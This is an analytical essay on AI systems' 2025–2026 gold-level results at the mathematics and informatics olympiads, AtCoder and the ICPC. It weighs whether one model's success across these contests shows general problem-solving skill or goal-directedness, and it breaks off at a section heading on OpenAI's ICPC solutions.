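# Did one reasoning model win gold in mathematics, informatics and programming in 2025, and does that show general goal-directedness?

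## The three contests, the models and the claim at issue

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each reported that an AI system had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Over the next two months, OpenAI reported a gold-level result at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and both companies reported gold-level results at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. OpenAI said it had entered its mathematics model in the IOI unmodified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). The results raise the question of whether one system now has a general ability to solve problems, and whether such an ability would bring a general tendency to pursue goals.

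### The contests

The IMO began in 1959 and admits up to six students per country, all under 20. Contestants attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, three a day over two days, with four and a half hours each day and no calculators. Each problem requires a complete proof, which markers score from 0 to 7 for correctness, completeness and clarity. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a country's team leaders and a separate group of coordinators assess each script independently against an approved marking scheme, then agree on a whole-number score.

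The score needed for gold changes from year to year because medals go to about half the contestants, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. According to the IMO's *Results*, it was 35 points out of 42 in 2025, up from 29 the year before, and 72 of 630 contestants reached it. A contestant can score 35 with five perfect solutions and a zero. Three of the six British contestants won gold that way, as the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows, and OpenAI's and Google's systems had the same total. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 26 students scored higher, so the other 46 gold medallists tied with the AI systems.

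At the IOI, contestants also work alone, but they write programs. They get six tasks worth 100 points each, three on each of two five-hour days. The organisers divide every task into subtasks, which often require the same program under easier or harder limits. A grading server runs each submission on hidden test cases and returns the score for every subtask, with a brief reason for one failed case, such as a wrong output or a timeout. A contestant may submit up to 50 times per task, and their best score on each subtask counts. The rules of the IOI (2025) give the example of a first program that earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and a second that earns 0 and 40. The contestant ends with 70, although neither program scored more than 40. According to the IOI's statistics, gold in 2025 required 438.30 points out of 600, and 28 of 330 contestants earned it.

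AI systems tried the same tasks outside this ranking. The IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record one company taking part on site under supervision and four off site, where the organisers could not guarantee the extent of human intervention.

In the ICPC World Finals, teams of three students from the same university share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals, in Baku, had twelve problems, and a program had to pass every hidden test to earn any credit. The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted program, plus 20 penalty minutes for each earlier program rejected on that problem. Programs that fail to compile add no penalty.

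The ICPC awards gold to the top four teams, whatever their scores. On the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025), the first three teams solved eleven, ten and ten problems, and Tsinghua University took the last gold with nine. Thirteen other teams also solved nine. Tsinghua beat the next team, Peking University, by 22 minutes of total time, about the time penalty for one rejected program. No team solved problem C.

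These rules affect how much a machine can gain from making many attempts. A system that can write hundreds of programs benefits from the IOI's 50 tries, detailed feedback and credit combined across submissions. The ICPC also allows repeated tries, but it gives no partial scores and adds penalty time for failures. IMO contestants hand in their proofs and get no feedback before marking.

### One problem as a proof and as a program

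An olympiad problem might involve a tournament in which every player meets every other player once and no match ends in a draw. The task would be to prove that, whatever the results, the players can stand in a line so that each beat the next.

A proof can build the line one player at a time. Suppose some players already stand in a valid line and Ana arrives. If she beat anyone in it, she goes directly in front of the first person she beat. If anyone is directly ahead of her, that person must have beaten her, because she did not beat them and there are no draws. If she beat nobody, she goes to the end, behind someone who beat her. The line is valid either way, so the argument works for any number of players.

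The same problem can be set as a programming task. The program can look up who won any match, and must print a valid line for 1,000 players using at most 10,000 look-ups. The idea in the proof still works, but searching the line from the front for each player's place can take 499,500 look-ups in total. A better program compares Ana with the player in the middle of the line. If she beat that player, it searches the front half, and otherwise the back half, and it keeps halving until it finds her place. This takes at most ten look-ups per player and fewer than 9,000 in total. At the IOI, a program that tries every possible order might earn the points for a subtask with eight players, and the slow insertion method might earn those for a subtask with a hundred, but neither would earn anything at the ICPC.

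Both versions depend on the same idea, that a new player always fits somewhere in the line. The proof has to hold for every possible tournament, and a marker can deduct points for a gap in the argument even when the conclusion is true. But the proof doesn't have to provide an efficient method, or any usable method. A student could get full marks by taking the longest valid line and showing that anyone left out would fit into it, which contradicts its being the longest. The program has to be fast and free of bugs, but its author doesn't need to know why it works, so a lucky guess that passes the hidden tests scores as well as a solution the author understands.

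### How developers train and run the models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers first produce a base model by adjusting the weights so that the network predicts the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it further, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples.

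A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thought before it answers. On the tournament problem, the model might work through the case of three players, guess a rule, find that it fails for four and start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this training from ordinary next-word training because the model learns to use extra computation to explore, verify and refine its intermediate steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites evidence that such reasoning helps mostly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and does little to improve recall of general knowledge.

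Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known result or a set of program tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the name used in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a small model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. A computer compiled and ran all 1,024 programs, scoring each 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The method compares each program's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights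 to make the passing programs more likely. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no score differs from the average, so the model learns mainly from problems it solves only some of the time.

Proofs in ordinary language have no such test. Sheryl Hsu, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's IMO result, told Scientific American that reasoning models had earlier done very well on easily verified tasks, and that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. One option is to have language models grade the proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model on proofs this way for a system that entered the 2026 olympiad, as described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. But model judges can be wrong. Two separate sets of them gave the system's entry roughly 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the models had credited flawed proofs.

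Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, through longer reasoning or more attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift towards it and away from ever larger initial training. It can determine whether a model's score reaches a medal threshold. Ficek and colleagues' small coding model, fully trained, averaged 291 points on the 2025 IOI tasks with one attempt per task. With many attempts and 50 submissions per task, the same weights averaged 468, well over the gold line.

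A scaffold is the code and procedure around a model that prompts it, runs its programs and chooses which answers to submit. The scaffold used for that 468 had the model write up to 200 programs per round, discarded those that did not compile, grouped similar ones and submitted ten that differed from each other. It then put the best earlier programs and their scores into the prompt for the next round, and ran five rounds in all. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

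An ensemble is a set of models whose attempts are pooled before an answer is chosen. Moshkov and colleagues used three checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights), which together wrote 384 proof attempts per problem in the first round. In their experiments, doubling the attempts from one checkpoint added little, but a second checkpoint solved problems that the first could not, so an ensemble can outscore each of its members.

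### What "the same model" can mean

Accounts of the 2025 results lean heavily on the phrase "the same model". It can mean at least five things.

- The same weights used alone. A tester runs one set of weights on both contests, with no other model involved. With one attempt per problem, the standard Nemotron 3 Ultra earned 45.5% of the points on the 2025 IOI tasks and solved 54.0% of the 2025 ICPC problems on average, in tests by Ficek and colleagues.
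- The same weights inside a larger system. OpenAI's IOI entry was of this kind: according to The Decoder, the IMO model was the strongest member of an ensemble. Other models and the scaffold may account for part of such a score.
- Another version from the same model family. Companies release models of different sizes and dates under one name. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion weights and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, and on single attempts at the 2025 IOI tasks Nano earned less than half as many points.
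- The same base model with different later training. Nemotron 3 Ultra lay behind gold-level scores in both subjects in 2026: 30 points at the IMO, where gold took 29, and 535.4 in an unofficial run on the IOI tasks, where gold took 361.12. But the two systems relied on specialist models, meaning models given further training for one kind of task or contest. Moshkov and colleagues trained their proof specialists from the general release of Ultra, and Ficek and colleagues trained their coding specialist from a different checkpoint.
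- The same training method. Two models can share no weights at all and still come from one recipe. Both of these teams used reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem, one to train Nano on programs and the other to train Ultra on proofs.

In the strict sense, two systems run the same model only if their weights are identical. A shared recipe shows only that engineers can use it to build a strong system in each subject, perhaps a separate one each time. Alex Wei, Hsu's colleague at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the team wanted general-purpose methods, hoping they would apply beyond mathematics. The methods could do so even if no single model were good at everything.

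### Transfer, multi-domain training and the inference to goals

Even if the same model, with identical weights, won gold in two contests, the medals wouldn't show whether its skills came from transfer or from multi-domain training. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, if developers train a model only on proofs and it then writes better programs, the skill has transferred. Multi-domain training is training on several kinds of task at once. It can produce success in each of them without any transfer, much as a student can pass chemistry and French by taking both courses.

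To tell whether a model's skill in one subject transferred from another or was trained separately, researchers need to know what the model trained on. Ideally, they also train a copy of the model on one subject only and measure its performance on the other before and after. Ficek and colleagues write that their gains "transfer beyond IOI", because Nano's success rate on the 2025 ICPC problems rose from 16.9% to 51.0%. They had kept those problems out of the training data, so the model had not simply seen the answers. But the data held 22,000 programming problems from 16 families of competitions and from online platforms, and the ICPC problems were the same kind of task. The gain is a good result on new problems within one domain. Transfer between programming and proofs, in either direction, would be stronger evidence of an ability common to both, since training on several domains may only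 build separate skills in one set of weights.

The argument from contest results to general goal-directedness has two steps. The first is that a single model that reaches gold level in mathematics, informatics and programming has general problem-solving skill. The second is that a system with that skill will also have general goal-directedness, a disposition to choose actions for their outcomes across many situations, including ones outside its training.

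## OpenAI's specialised o1-ioi and general-purpose o3 on the 2024 olympiad

In February 2025, before that year's contests, OpenAI published *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which compared a system built for the IOI with general-purpose models. OpenAI had made the specialised system, o1-ioi, by training its general-purpose model o1 further on programming, and had entered it in the 2024 IOI. It then ran o1's successor, o3, on the same tasks without the hand-built procedure it had used for o1-ioi. o3 scored much higher, and OpenAI concluded that more reinforcement learning could replace such procedures.

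The 2024 scores are now out of date. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had full marks on three years of IOI tasks, according to Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard. Each worked inside an ordinary coding agent and left one final program per task, with no feedback on its score. But OpenAI described its 2024 methods in far more detail than its 2025 methods. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, note that OpenAI had not released details of the models or the selection procedure it used in 2025.

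### How OpenAI built o1-ioi

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning from a checkpoint of o1, this time emphasising hard programming problems. OpenAI wanted to improve the model's C++ and its use of test runs, and to get it to write answers in the IOI's submission format. The resulting model could write a program, run it, find a fault and revise the program within a single attempt.

The rest of the system was a scaffold that OpenAI's staff designed around the IOI's rules. Alex Wei, who later worked on the IMO result, was one of them. Suppose a task asks for the length of the shortest route between two towns, with one subtask for maps of ten towns and another for maps of 100,000. The scaffold made a separate version of the task for each subtask and removed the details of the others. The model then wrote 10,000 programs for each version. (OpenAI gives this figure per subtask when it describes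 the method, but per task when it describes the contest.)

Most of those programs would be wrong, and the official tests were hidden, so the scaffold had the model write its own tests. The model wrote some programs to generate random maps and others to check whether a map obeyed the subtask's limits. The scaffold kept a map if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256. It ran every candidate on all 256 maps and put candidates with identical answers into one cluster. Programs in a cluster might use different methods, but there was little reason to submit them all.

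Next, the scaffold ranked the clusters. A learned scoring function estimated each program's quality, and programs lost points for errors on the generated tests or failures on the public ones. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. OpenAI set the size of the penalties by trying random values in simulations of earlier IOIs.

The scaffold could then submit up to 50 programs per task. It cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the top program from the top cluster. Once a subtask had full marks, the scaffold stopped working on it and used the successful program to rule out candidates for the other subtasks. For example, if a program had full marks on ten-town maps, the scaffold discarded any candidate for larger maps that gave different answers on the small ones, since that candidate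 was almost certainly wrong.

### The result in 2024

OpenAI's o1-ioi had ten hours for the same six tasks as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI first announced this result in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), four days after the olympiad ended. According to the IOI's statistics, bronze required 216.97 points and gold 359.71, so o1-ioi missed a medal by about four points.

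OpenAI also estimated that fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points, 57 fewer than the system earned with its selection procedure. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per task and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The best score on each subtask counts, so on a task called Sphinx, programs that scored 50 and 43 points combined for 71.5.

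The higher score is not comparable with a human gold medal, because with 10,000 submissions the official grader identifies the good programs. But the result shows that o1-ioi's model could write programs worth a gold medal, and that much of its difficulty was in recognising them.

### o3 on the same tasks

OpenAI ran o3 on the 2024 tasks after the event, again with 50 submissions per task. It put each whole task into one prompt and had the model write 1,024 programs. It then submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, without clustering the programs first. o3 scored 395.64, about 36 points above the gold threshold.

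In its own reasoning, o3 did some of the checking that the scaffold had done for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slower but simpler, and compared the two programs' outputs. On the route task, the slow program might try every possible route across a small map. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes an example in which o3 compares two programs on random strings of one to four letters before it answers. OpenAI writes that such strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL", meaning that its staff did not program them in.

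In the same paper, OpenAI rates the models on Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests and rates users much as chess federations rate players. OpenAI simulated contests from late 2023 and 2024 and allowed ten submissions per problem.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without a selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | 96th |
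| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and selection added another 407, so most of o1-ioi's advantage over o1 came from the scaffold. o3 was rated 510 points above the complete system. On a chess-style scale, a competitor with that large a lead finishes ahead about 95% of the time.

An outside test also suggests that the extra training achieved little at the IOI. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tested more than 40 models on the 2024 tasks, using a selection method similar to OpenAI's. The ordinary o1 came very close to the bronze line with 50 programs per subtask. o1-ioi had also finished just below bronze, despite its further training and a much larger pool of programs. The comparison is rough because the selection methods differed and Hugging Face may not have tested the checkpoint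 that o1-ioi started from.

o3's rating depended on selection too. OpenAI had it write 1,162 programs per Codeforces problem and used a learned scoring function to rank them. On one problem only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten picked at random would have had about a 5% chance of including one. The ranking put a correct program first. The rating of 2724 therefore belongs to o3 together with a good selector. Nobody wrote the selector's rules by hand, but it's still an addition to the model.

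### Why o3's higher score doesn't settle the question

OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning "alone" can produce state-of-the-art programming, without domain-specific heuristics. The IOI scores support a narrower claim, that o3 could reach gold level without a selection procedure designed for the IOI. They don't measure how much of the improvement came from dropping specialisation, because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

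The largest change was the model. OpenAI (2025) said when it launched o3 that it had used an additional order of magnitude of both training compute and test-time reasoning, and had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools. The programming tests used early checkpoints, so the exact difference in compute is unclear, but o3 certainly had more training than o1-ioi. The IOI test used a later checkpoint than the Codeforces test, with newer training data.

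A cleaner experiment would run both models with both procedures. OpenAI gives o1-ioi's score with the hand-built procedure and with random selection, but o3's score only with the rule that favours long reasoning. o3 might have scored higher with the procedure made for o1-ioi. Without that score, we can't tell whether the hand-built procedure would no longer improve the result or could still improve it but wasn't needed for gold.

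Samadi and colleagues compared selection methods on a single model, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had it write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning earned 277.36 points, fewer than the 300.10 from random selection. They then tried a hand-built procedure inspired by o1-ioi's. It clustered programs by their outputs, and the model judged pairs of programs from different clusters in a tournament. This raised the score to 446.75, above that year's gold line, which the other two methods had fallen well short of. Selecting the programs with the longest reasoning was enough for o3, but that depends on something about o3, perhaps a closer link between long reasoning and correct answers.

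The number of attempts may matter as much as the way of choosing between them. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, includes 89 IOI tasks from 2010 to 2024. o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI launched alongside o3, earned full marks in 6.5% of single attempts at these tasks. With five attempts per task, it solved 14.8% of them. These figures leave out partial credit, so they can't be converted into IOI points. OpenAI did not publish a score for o3 with only one program per IOI task, and o3's score of 395.64 came from a pool of 1,024 programs for each task.

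The comparison also sets a newer general model against an older specialised one, and developers can specialise newer models too. For instance, Ficek and colleagues report that Nvidia's 2026 coding specialist outscored the best human contestant on that year's IOI tasks. A general model can outscore an older specialist even if further training on the contest would still improve the general model.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o3's training

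o3 is "general-purpose" in the sense that OpenAI did not give it a contest procedure designed by hand. That leaves open how much programming it had practised. During training, OpenAI checked the model's progress on a validation set made up mainly of problems from Codeforces' Division 2, its easier tier. When the results became very strong, it built the harder Division 1 test behind the published rating. A validation set measures progress and does not itself teach the model. Still, its use shows that OpenAI was watching o3's performance on contest problems while the training was under way.

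The paper doesn't say how many programming problems o3's reinforcement learning used or what share of the total they made up. It also doesn't say whether they included past IOI tasks or the problems OpenAI had chosen for o1-ioi. The system card OpenAI published with o3 adds only broad categories of data: public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated.

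Competitive programmers routinely test a fast program against a slow one. This is called stress testing, and descriptions of it are easy to find online. The claim that o3's strategies emerged in training could therefore mean that o3 discovered this one through trial and error, or that training strengthened a habit it had already picked up from text. Either would count as learning, but the second is less surprising and would depend more on the material available for programming.

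To rule out memorised answers, OpenAI searched o3's training set and found no copies of the 2024 IOI tasks. The contest also took place after the training data's cut-off date. Similar problems are harder to exclude. At the olympiad, Poland objected that the task Hieroglyphs strongly resembled one from its own national contest seven years earlier, according to the IOI's minutes. Other delegations said that Mosaic was very similar to a problem on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The scientific committee thought the differences were large enough and recommended keeping both tasks. o3's score may therefore partly reflect training on similar problems, though this doesn't make it unfair, since human contestants could have practised on the older problems too.

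The paper offers some evidence that o3's ability extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, with no specialised selection procedure. But these are also programming tasks. The paper includes no experiment in which a model is trained on mathematics alone and then tested on programming, so its results can't show whether o3's programming ability transferred from other subjects or came from direct training. The same uncertainty applies to the 2025 olympiad. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained no custom model for it, but the model it entered could still have trained on many programming problems.

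## OpenAI's mathematics model at the 2025 informatics olympiad

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that the model behind its IMO result had also been the strongest part of its entry at the IOI. The entry scored 533.29 points out of 600, more than all but five of the 330 human contestants. A year earlier, OpenAI's o1-ioi had narrowly missed a bronze medal. The 2025 score is well documented, but the claim that one unchanged model did so well in both subjects rests on statements by OpenAI's researchers.

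### The IMO result

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduces the announcement by Alex Wei, who led the work. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access.

The IMO's organisers graded Google's proofs but not OpenAI's, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*. OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. It also posted the proofs online, where any mathematician can check them. Wei called their style "a little atrocious" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The model gave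 no answer to the sixth problem, even though the team had used a lot of computation on it.

Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" but a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques. He said these techniques made it much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as proofs that take experts hours to grade. The model also thought for hours, while o1 had thought for seconds. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had also scaled up parallel computation, with "a multi-agent component" that he declined to describe. The IMO score, like the IOI score, therefore reflects both a model and some procedure for running it.

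It's less clear how much the model had practised olympiad mathematics. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that "very little IMO-specific work" had gone into it and that OpenAI had simply continued to train its general-purpose base models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). His wording suggests that there was some IMO-specific work. Wei belonged to a team called MathGen, which spent about two months on its final preparations for the IMO. Scientific American describes the plan as a bet that the team could use the competition's problems to train a model to think for hours. The journalist's wording may be loose, but OpenAI has not said which problems it used.

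Google was more specific about its own IMO system, saying it had trained the system on theorem-proving data, among other things, and given it solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching the IMO (quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). In a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, one participant wrote that he would happily believe OpenAI's model wasn't IMO-specific if the company published a paper on its methods (Lean community, 2025).

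### The score at the IOI

OpenAI entered the IOI's online track for AI systems. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the IMO team, said that the entry ranked first among the AI systems and would have placed sixth among the human contestants. It had the same five-hour sessions and limit of 50 submissions per task as the human contestants. OpenAI said it had no internet access and only a basic terminal for running programs. OpenAI also noted that the organisers had not directly supervised the run, which is consistent with the caveat about off-site entries in the IOI's minutes.

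The announcement gave OpenAI's rank, and two later papers give the score. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports 88.9%, citing Hsu's posts. Samadi and colleagues break the score down by task and list it alongside the human results and their own best run with gpt-oss-120b.

| Task | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Top human contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
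| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 87.66 | 100 |
| World Map | 93 | 72 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Migrations | 65 | 22.09 | 91.23 |
| Obstacles | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 533.29 | 446.75 | 591.23 |

OpenAI's total was 95 points above the gold cutoff, so its gold-level result did not depend on a lucky subtask. Its performance was uneven across problems. The open-weight system scored higher on Triple Peaks, and the best silver medallist, who finished with 436.72 points, beat OpenAI's entry on World Map and Migrations. About half of OpenAI's lead over the open-weight system came from Migrations.

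### What OpenAI said about the model

Hsu said that OpenAI had trained no model specifically for the IOI. The entry was an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, with a light scaffold in place of the elaborate procedure that OpenAI had built for o1-ioi.

According to Brown, OpenAI tested its mathematics model on other subjects after the IMO and found that it also excelled at programming, among other things. The company then used the model at the IOI without modification, and it performed best of the models in the ensemble. Another model and a simple heuristic chose which programs to submit. The Decoder paraphrases these statements from Brown.

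If Brown is right, the same weights were part of two different gold-level systems. At the IMO the model wrote proofs without tools. At the IOI it had a terminal, other models wrote programs alongside it, and a separate model helped choose among the programs. That is still a stronger claim than OpenAI could make for o3, which it had tested on programming but not, in the same paper, on olympiad proofs. o3 also did badly when the evaluation site MathArena tested released models on the 2025 IMO problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points out of 42 and o3 earned fewer, according to The Decoder. A model could evidently excel at contest programming and still fail at the IMO, which makes a model that excels at both more interesting.

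Brown also suggested that by the following year the model itself might outperform any scaffold the team could devise. Later results partly support him. The two models with full marks on the Vals AI leaderboard needed only one final program per task, although the tasks were already public when the models were tested.

### What outsiders can check

The scores are the most reliable part of the evidence because they come from the IOI's hidden tests, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI's judgement of its own programs.

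The test results don't reveal who or what wrote a program. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that its staff gave the system no help during the contest and that the weights were identical to those used at the IMO. There is no particular reason to doubt either claim, since Brown's statement was specific and several colleagues would have known if it was false. But OpenAI keeps the weights private, so no outsider can compare the two models or run the IMO model alone on the IOI tasks.

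If the IMO model's weights were unchanged, as claimed, it also could not have trained on the IOI tasks, because OpenAI announced its IMO result on 19 July 2025, before those tasks were public. Huang points out that a model's official knowledge cut-off doesn't rule out such training, because developers can add newer material in later stages. The argument from unchanged weights covers only the IMO model, since OpenAI did not identify the others in the ensemble.

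OpenAI left out three facts that affect what the result means.

- **The amount of programming in the training data.** OpenAI's general-purpose models may have practised on thousands of contest problems, including old IOI tasks.
- **Each model's share of the points.** Under the IOI's scoring, one model can make up for subtasks that another fails, so Brown's ranking of the models doesn't show how many points the IMO model would have earned alone. It would still have reached gold if losing the other models had cost the entry less than 95 points, which is plausible but untested. At the ICPC a month later OpenAI was more forthcoming, and credited GPT-5 with eleven problems and an experimental model with the twelfth, as Willison (2025) records.
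- **The computation used.** Samadi and colleagues show how much this can matter. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, their system averaged only 332.27 points, well below the gold line. The larger run produced about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to generate the programs and as many again to rank them. OpenAI may have used less than this or far more.

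### Whether training on proofs improved the programming

In Brown's account, a small team prepared a model for a mathematics contest, and OpenAI discovered only afterwards how good it was at programming. Learning to write proofs could have made the model a better programmer, but this order of events does not establish that. It would be a case of transfer if the final training consisted mostly of proofs and the model's programming improved during it.

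But the model may have trained on programming and mathematics at the same time. Tworek described its training as a continuation of OpenAI's general work, and the company had been using reinforcement learning on programming problems since at least o1. The IMO allowed no tools, but the model had to use a terminal at the IOI, which suggests it had practised with tools before. If so, its two successes could come from training in both subjects.

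A better base model is another possible cause. Tworek said that ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI system from that summer, ran on an earlier version built on an older base model. The IMO model therefore probably started from a newer one, which could have raised its scores in both subjects even before any training on proofs. Longer thinking could also have raised its scores in both.

OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by training a second copy of the base model in the same way but without the proofs, then testing both copies on the IOI tasks. An easier check would be to compare the IMO model with the checkpoint it had started from. OpenAI reported neither comparison. Wei answered cautiously when an interviewer for Sequoia Capital asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. He said only that the team had focused on better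 general techniques for reinforcement learning and was excited to use them in other domains.

The IOI result also provides little evidence that the method works on hard-to-verify tasks, which is the part Brown presented as new, because a computer can check an IOI program in seconds. In the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one sceptic wanted convincing technical arguments that the approach would generalise, and said the IMO score was what he would have expected from applying more reinforcement learning to bigger models. Another commenter doubted that mathematical proofs were a good example of a hard-to-verify task. The IOI result partly addresses the sceptic's doubt about generalisation, because the model also did well in a second subject, but ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already worked well in that subject. Success at a task such as judging a business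 plan, where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, would be better evidence for Brown's claim.

### Tworek on a shared reinforcement learning system

In the week of the IMO announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software to carry out tasks for its users. That week OpenAI also came second in an AtCoder programming contest. Tworek said all three results came from the same reinforcement learning system, according to The Decoder.

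The three results shared a way of training but did not all come from one model, since Tworek himself said that ChatGPT agent used an older base model. Hsu made a more modest claim when her interviewer asked about the connection with ChatGPT agent. She said that everyone at OpenAI used the same infrastructure and that they hoped to apply the IMO techniques to the agent and other products later.

Tworek's statement is still informative. Writing a proof, tuning a program for hours and booking a trip through a browser are quite different activities, and using one training system for all of them makes it cheaper to build models with many skills. But his statement doesn't show that training in one activity improves the others, or that a model trained for all three would carry an aim from one to another.

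### AtCoder, from second place to first

AtCoder's annual World Tour Finals have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants work on a problem for which nobody can compute the best answer in the time available, so they keep adjusting their programs until the contest ends. They might have to plan routes for a fleet of delivery vans, for example, with a higher score for a shorter total distance. In the algorithm division, as at the IOI, a program must compute an exact answer efficiently.

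In July 2025 an OpenAI model entered the heuristic division and worked for ten hours without human help. It led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it near the end, and it finished second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists. OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model it used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Tworek's remark links that model to the IMO model's training system, but not to its weights. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The IOI result came only weeks later, so OpenAI's system could place near the top of a contest for school students while still being some way behind the best adult programmers.

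A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they expected to favour humans, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. His opinion carries some weight because he had won the year before and had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's performance.

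The algorithm division lasted seven hours, and OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It finished with 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Dębiak commented that AI had moved past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

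Most of what is known about the 2026 system comes from Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. During the broadcast of the algorithm division, he described it as a model with a small scaffold for using more test-time compute. It had no internet access. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and could have been GPT-5.6 itself or a related model with further training. Minaiev said that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of these problems. He also said the team had tested the system on earlier AtCoder contests, where it typically solved every problem in under an hour. These tests show that OpenAI had prepared for this kind of contest, though they may not have involved any training.

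OpenAI has not said whether the 2026 model descends from the IMO model, or whether the same weights won both divisions. Even if the same weights did, that would show breadth only within programming. The claim that a single model could both write proofs and program would still depend on Brown's account of the 2025 IOI.

The heuristic contests resemble sustained goal pursuit more closely than anything at the IMO or IOI, because the system had to keep raising one score for hours with nobody directing it. But AtCoder set that goal and decided when the contest ended. This is task-bound goal pursuit, which means working towards the outcome a task sets, and only while the task lasts. A system could be very good at it without having any aim that continues after the final submission.

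## OpenAI and Google at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

On 4 September 2025, OpenAI and Google ran AI systems on the same twelve ICPC problems that university teams were attempting in Baku. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, Google's solved ten, and the best human team solved eleven. These results extended both companies' success to a harder programming contest, but neither company said it had entered the model behind its IMO gold. OpenAI credited eleven of its solutions to GPT-5, and Google had trained its system on very hard programming problems.

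### OpenAI's twelve solutions

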